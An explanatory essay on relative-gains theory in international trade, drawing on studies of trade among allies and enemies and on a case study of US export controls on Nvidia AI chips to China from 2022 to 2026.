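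However, allies often have similar governments and interests, which could explain the extra trade. James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Tressa Tabares (1998), in *The Political Determinants of International Trade*, re-examined trade among the major powers and found that shared interests and joint democracy were associated with more trade, but alliances were not.

### Trade with the enemy

If relative gains often block cooperation, they should do so most clearly between states that are about to fight. Liberman found that rivals kept trading to a surprising extent before the two world wars. Britain traded freely with Germany until 1914. The United States sold Japan scrap metal until 1940 and oil until the summer of 1941, although Japan had been at war in China since 1937.

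There were several great powers in both periods, so this evidence supports the claim that relative gains matter less when there are more states. It is also relevant to the cost of force, because governments that soon went to war can't have considered war unthinkable, though they may not have expected that particular war. In the American case, sensitivity to relative gains rose late, as the danger became plain.

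Trade during a war is a harder test for the institutionalists, because the two sides are already using force. *Sleeping with the Enemy*, a study of seven pairs of states since 1870, compared the trend in each pair's trade before a war with the trend during and after it. In most cases war had no significant effect on trade, though it sometimes caused a temporary fall. The study could have missed moderate effects because it covered only seven pairs, but realists would have predicted a collapse in trade.

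The book *Trade in War* argues that a state at war decides whether to keep trading a product with its enemy based on how soon the enemy could convert the product into battlefield strength and how much revenue the state itself would lose by stopping the trade.

| | Enemy converts its gains quickly | Enemy converts its gains slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stopping would lose a lot of revenue** | Trade | Trade |
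| **Stopping would lose little revenue** | Don't trade | Trade |

Only one of the four cases rules out trade. A state should stop selling explosives but can keep selling a product that the enemy can't use before the war ends. This is close to the combined condition, with the end of the war as the deadline for conversion.

### What individuals choose

An experimenter can rule out cheating and lobbying by telling people exactly what each country will get. David Rousseau's *Motivations for Choice* (2002) asked participants to make decisions in which their own side and another side gained different amounts. Their concern for relative gains depended partly on the situation and partly on their beliefs. The effect of the situation supports Powell, who expected sensitivity to relative gains to depend on circumstances such as the cost of using force. The effect of beliefs is harder to explain with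 his theory, which implies that two people in the same circumstances should be equally sensitive.

In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim (2017) used a survey experiment on Americans to vary who gained and who lost from a trade policy. Respondents valued American gains more than foreign ones, which is compatible with a *k* of 0. But some, who saw trade as a competition between countries, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both. Mutz and Kim's experiment measures *k* itself and doesn't test any of the three quantities. They found that some people have a positive *k* even when nobody has mentioned force.

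Politicians need votes, so part of a government's *k* may come from elections rather than from any danger abroad. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, an article on American trade with China, notes that senators from both parties have stressed the importance of winning against China, or at least not losing.

### American chips for China, 2022 to 2025

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary trade, where gains turn into power slowly. US policy on selling AI chips to China is a better guide to frontier AI. Each change in the rules is some evidence of how the US government weighs revenue against China's computing power.

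In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Taken literally, this means that the United States cares only about the size of its lead in advanced chips.

The controls that followed in October were milder than that. They barred sales of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, but left most of the chip trade alone. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon designed slightly weaker versions that it could still sell to China. The US government banned those a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, that met the new limits.

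Over the next two years, the United States both tightened and loosened its export controls on chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It had halted sales of the H20 chip to China in April, but allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025).

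In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell series, so this was a return to the approach Sullivan had rejected.

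### The rules in December 2026

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the third quarter, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

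Nvidia stopped in November, just after Washington tightened its rules again.

The new rule, in force since 19 November, is mainly about data centres outside China. Chinese companies couldn't legally import some American chips, but they had been able to rent them in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 760 H200s, which is a small amount for a company that trains frontier models. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

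China can still buy H200s with a licence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that these remained the most advanced chips China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Congress may soon write that limit into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, one of which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

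Chinese developers seem to be getting around these limits. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. As in the earlier example with several chip suppliers, refusing to sell does little to hold China back if it can get access to the chips anyway. The November rule makes more sense as an attempt to make earlier refusals work than as a sign that Washington had begun to care more about China's gains.

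### Other reasons to sell or refuse

One argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps the country dependent on American technology. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to it. If Chinese companies can buy good American chips, they have less reason to buy from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which then have less money to improve their own chips.

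This is also an argument about relative gains, but it uses a different estimate of what China gains. Suppose a sale brings the United States 25 and gives China 60 in computing power. If the sale also sets back China's chip industry by 40, China's net gain is only 20, and the United States should sell however high its *k* is. If the setback is only 10, China's net gain is 50, and the United States should refuse when *k* is above 1. Two officials who fear China equally can disagree about selling the H200 because they disagree about how much the sale would set back China's chip industry. So a looser rule isn't necessarily evidence of a low *k*.

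Washington may also have allowed the chip sales in exchange for magnets. Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to a deal on Chinese magnets made from rare-earth metals, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. If the magnets were worth another 20 to the United States, it gained 45 from the exchange instead of 25, and should have accepted even at a much higher *k*.

Lobbying is another explanation. Huang spent years arguing that the United States would hurt itself by giving up the Chinese market. The government also stood to gain revenue, since a quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million. The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, though his bureau is supposed to guard against dangerous exports.

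Domestic politics can also push states to refuse cooperation. Senate Democrats attacked Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping during Xi's visit in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). In November, the Nvidia spying allegations made tighter laws more likely, according to the Deccan Chronicle article *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

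American departments seem to want different things. The Commerce Department normally writes export controls, but its Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Lutnick about chip restrictions, though he later played down the disagreement. The models treat a state as a single actor with one *k*, but American policy may depend on which department prevails.

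The amount the United States loses by refusing a sale has also changed. Technopolis News cites a bank's forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that overall revenue wouldn't suffer because customers were already waiting for its newer chips. If she is right, the United States gives up very little by refusing China. Suppose another customer would have bought nearly all of the chips, so the United States gains only 2 from selling them to China, while China still gains 60. The United States should then refuse at any *k* above about 0.03, which means that even a government that hardly cared about relative gains would refuse.

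### China's limits on buying and selling

China has also turned down chips. In August 2026 it approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two of its largest technology companies, but only case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States had licensed up to about 100,000 chips for each company, and that most had to stay outside mainland China. The companies could still use the computing power, while Chinese chipmakers kept more of the domestic market. The American rule of November threatens this arrangement because it applies to data centres abroad.

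Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. Bessent gave a similar explanation for the lack of orders and added that China's chipmakers were probably many years behind.

Fear of American gains is a doubtful explanation for China's refusal. In the example above, where the sale sets back China's chip industry by 40, China gains 20 and the United States gains 25. China should refuse for relative-gains reasons only if its *k* is above 4, which is very high. It seems more likely that Beijing puts the setback above 60, which would make the sale a bad deal whatever the Americans get. Beijing may also fear that Washington would cut off the supply during a crisis, which is a concern about bargaining power rather than war.

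China limits its exports as well. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths. It announced much wider limits that October but suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The United States suspended some of its own restrictions in turn.

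China's timing looks more like Tit-for-Tat than a simple attempt to deny its rival the gains from rare earths. It retaliated after American restrictions and eased its rare earth limits after concessions, whereas a state that only wanted denial would have kept the limits in place. Beijing has kept the threat of retaliation available. After the November rule, its foreign ministry complained of "economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

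### Talks on AI in 2026

The United States and China have meanwhile reached some agreements on AI itself. They set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September, then planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

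Such agreements hardly change who is ahead, and Bessent said that the military promise had nothing to do with competition. They also require little so far. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Nobody has explained how either side would check that the other keeps humans involved in military decisions.

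Trump would not accept measures that might slow American companies. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The September remark is unusually direct evidence of concern about relative gains, because Trump gave his country's position as the reason for his reluctance. But he has also opposed regulation of AI at home, so he might have rejected the same rules even if China had no AI companies.

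The same two governments are discussing lower tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's non-strategic goods, mostly farm products and consumer goods. Comparing these goods with chips may provide the clearest evidence in the record, because the rival, the number of other states and the cost of a war are the same for both. The main difference is how readily the goods convert into power, and Washington has been much more willing to trade the goods that convert slowly.

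### How sensitive does Washington look?

We can use the chip decisions to estimate the range in which American sensitivity lies. Suppose that the three chips would bring these gains. (The numbers are invented, but they reflect the fact that the better chips are more useful to China.)

| Chip | American gain | Chinese gain | United States should sell if *k* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 20 | 25 | 4 |
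| H200 | 25 | 40 | 1.67 |
| Blackwell | 30 | 90 | 0.5 |

In April 2025 Washington barred all three chips, which implies a *k* above 4. In July it allowed only the H20, which implies a *k* between 1.67 and 4. By December it was also willing to allow sales of the H200, which implies a *k* between 0.5 and 1.67. The cost of a war with China and the number of rivals did not change nearly enough in those eight months to explain the fall in *k*. Trade bargaining, lobbying and the argument about dependence explain it better.

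Since October 2022, neither Biden nor Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell its best chips to China, although the company wanted to. This policy has lasted through a change of president, a trade war and a truce. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. They are right if winning means having the largest possible lead, but a government with a moderate *k* would act much as Washington has, selling older chips and keeping the best ones back.

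American behaviour therefore seems to show moderate sensitivity to relative gains, with large fluctuations that mostly have other causes. China's sensitivity is harder to judge, because its refusals to buy American chips would make sense as industrial policy even if it didn't care what the United States gained. Washington's sensitivity would be better tested if demand for AI chips fell and Nvidia had Blackwells that nobody else wanted, because refusing to sell them to China would then be expensive.
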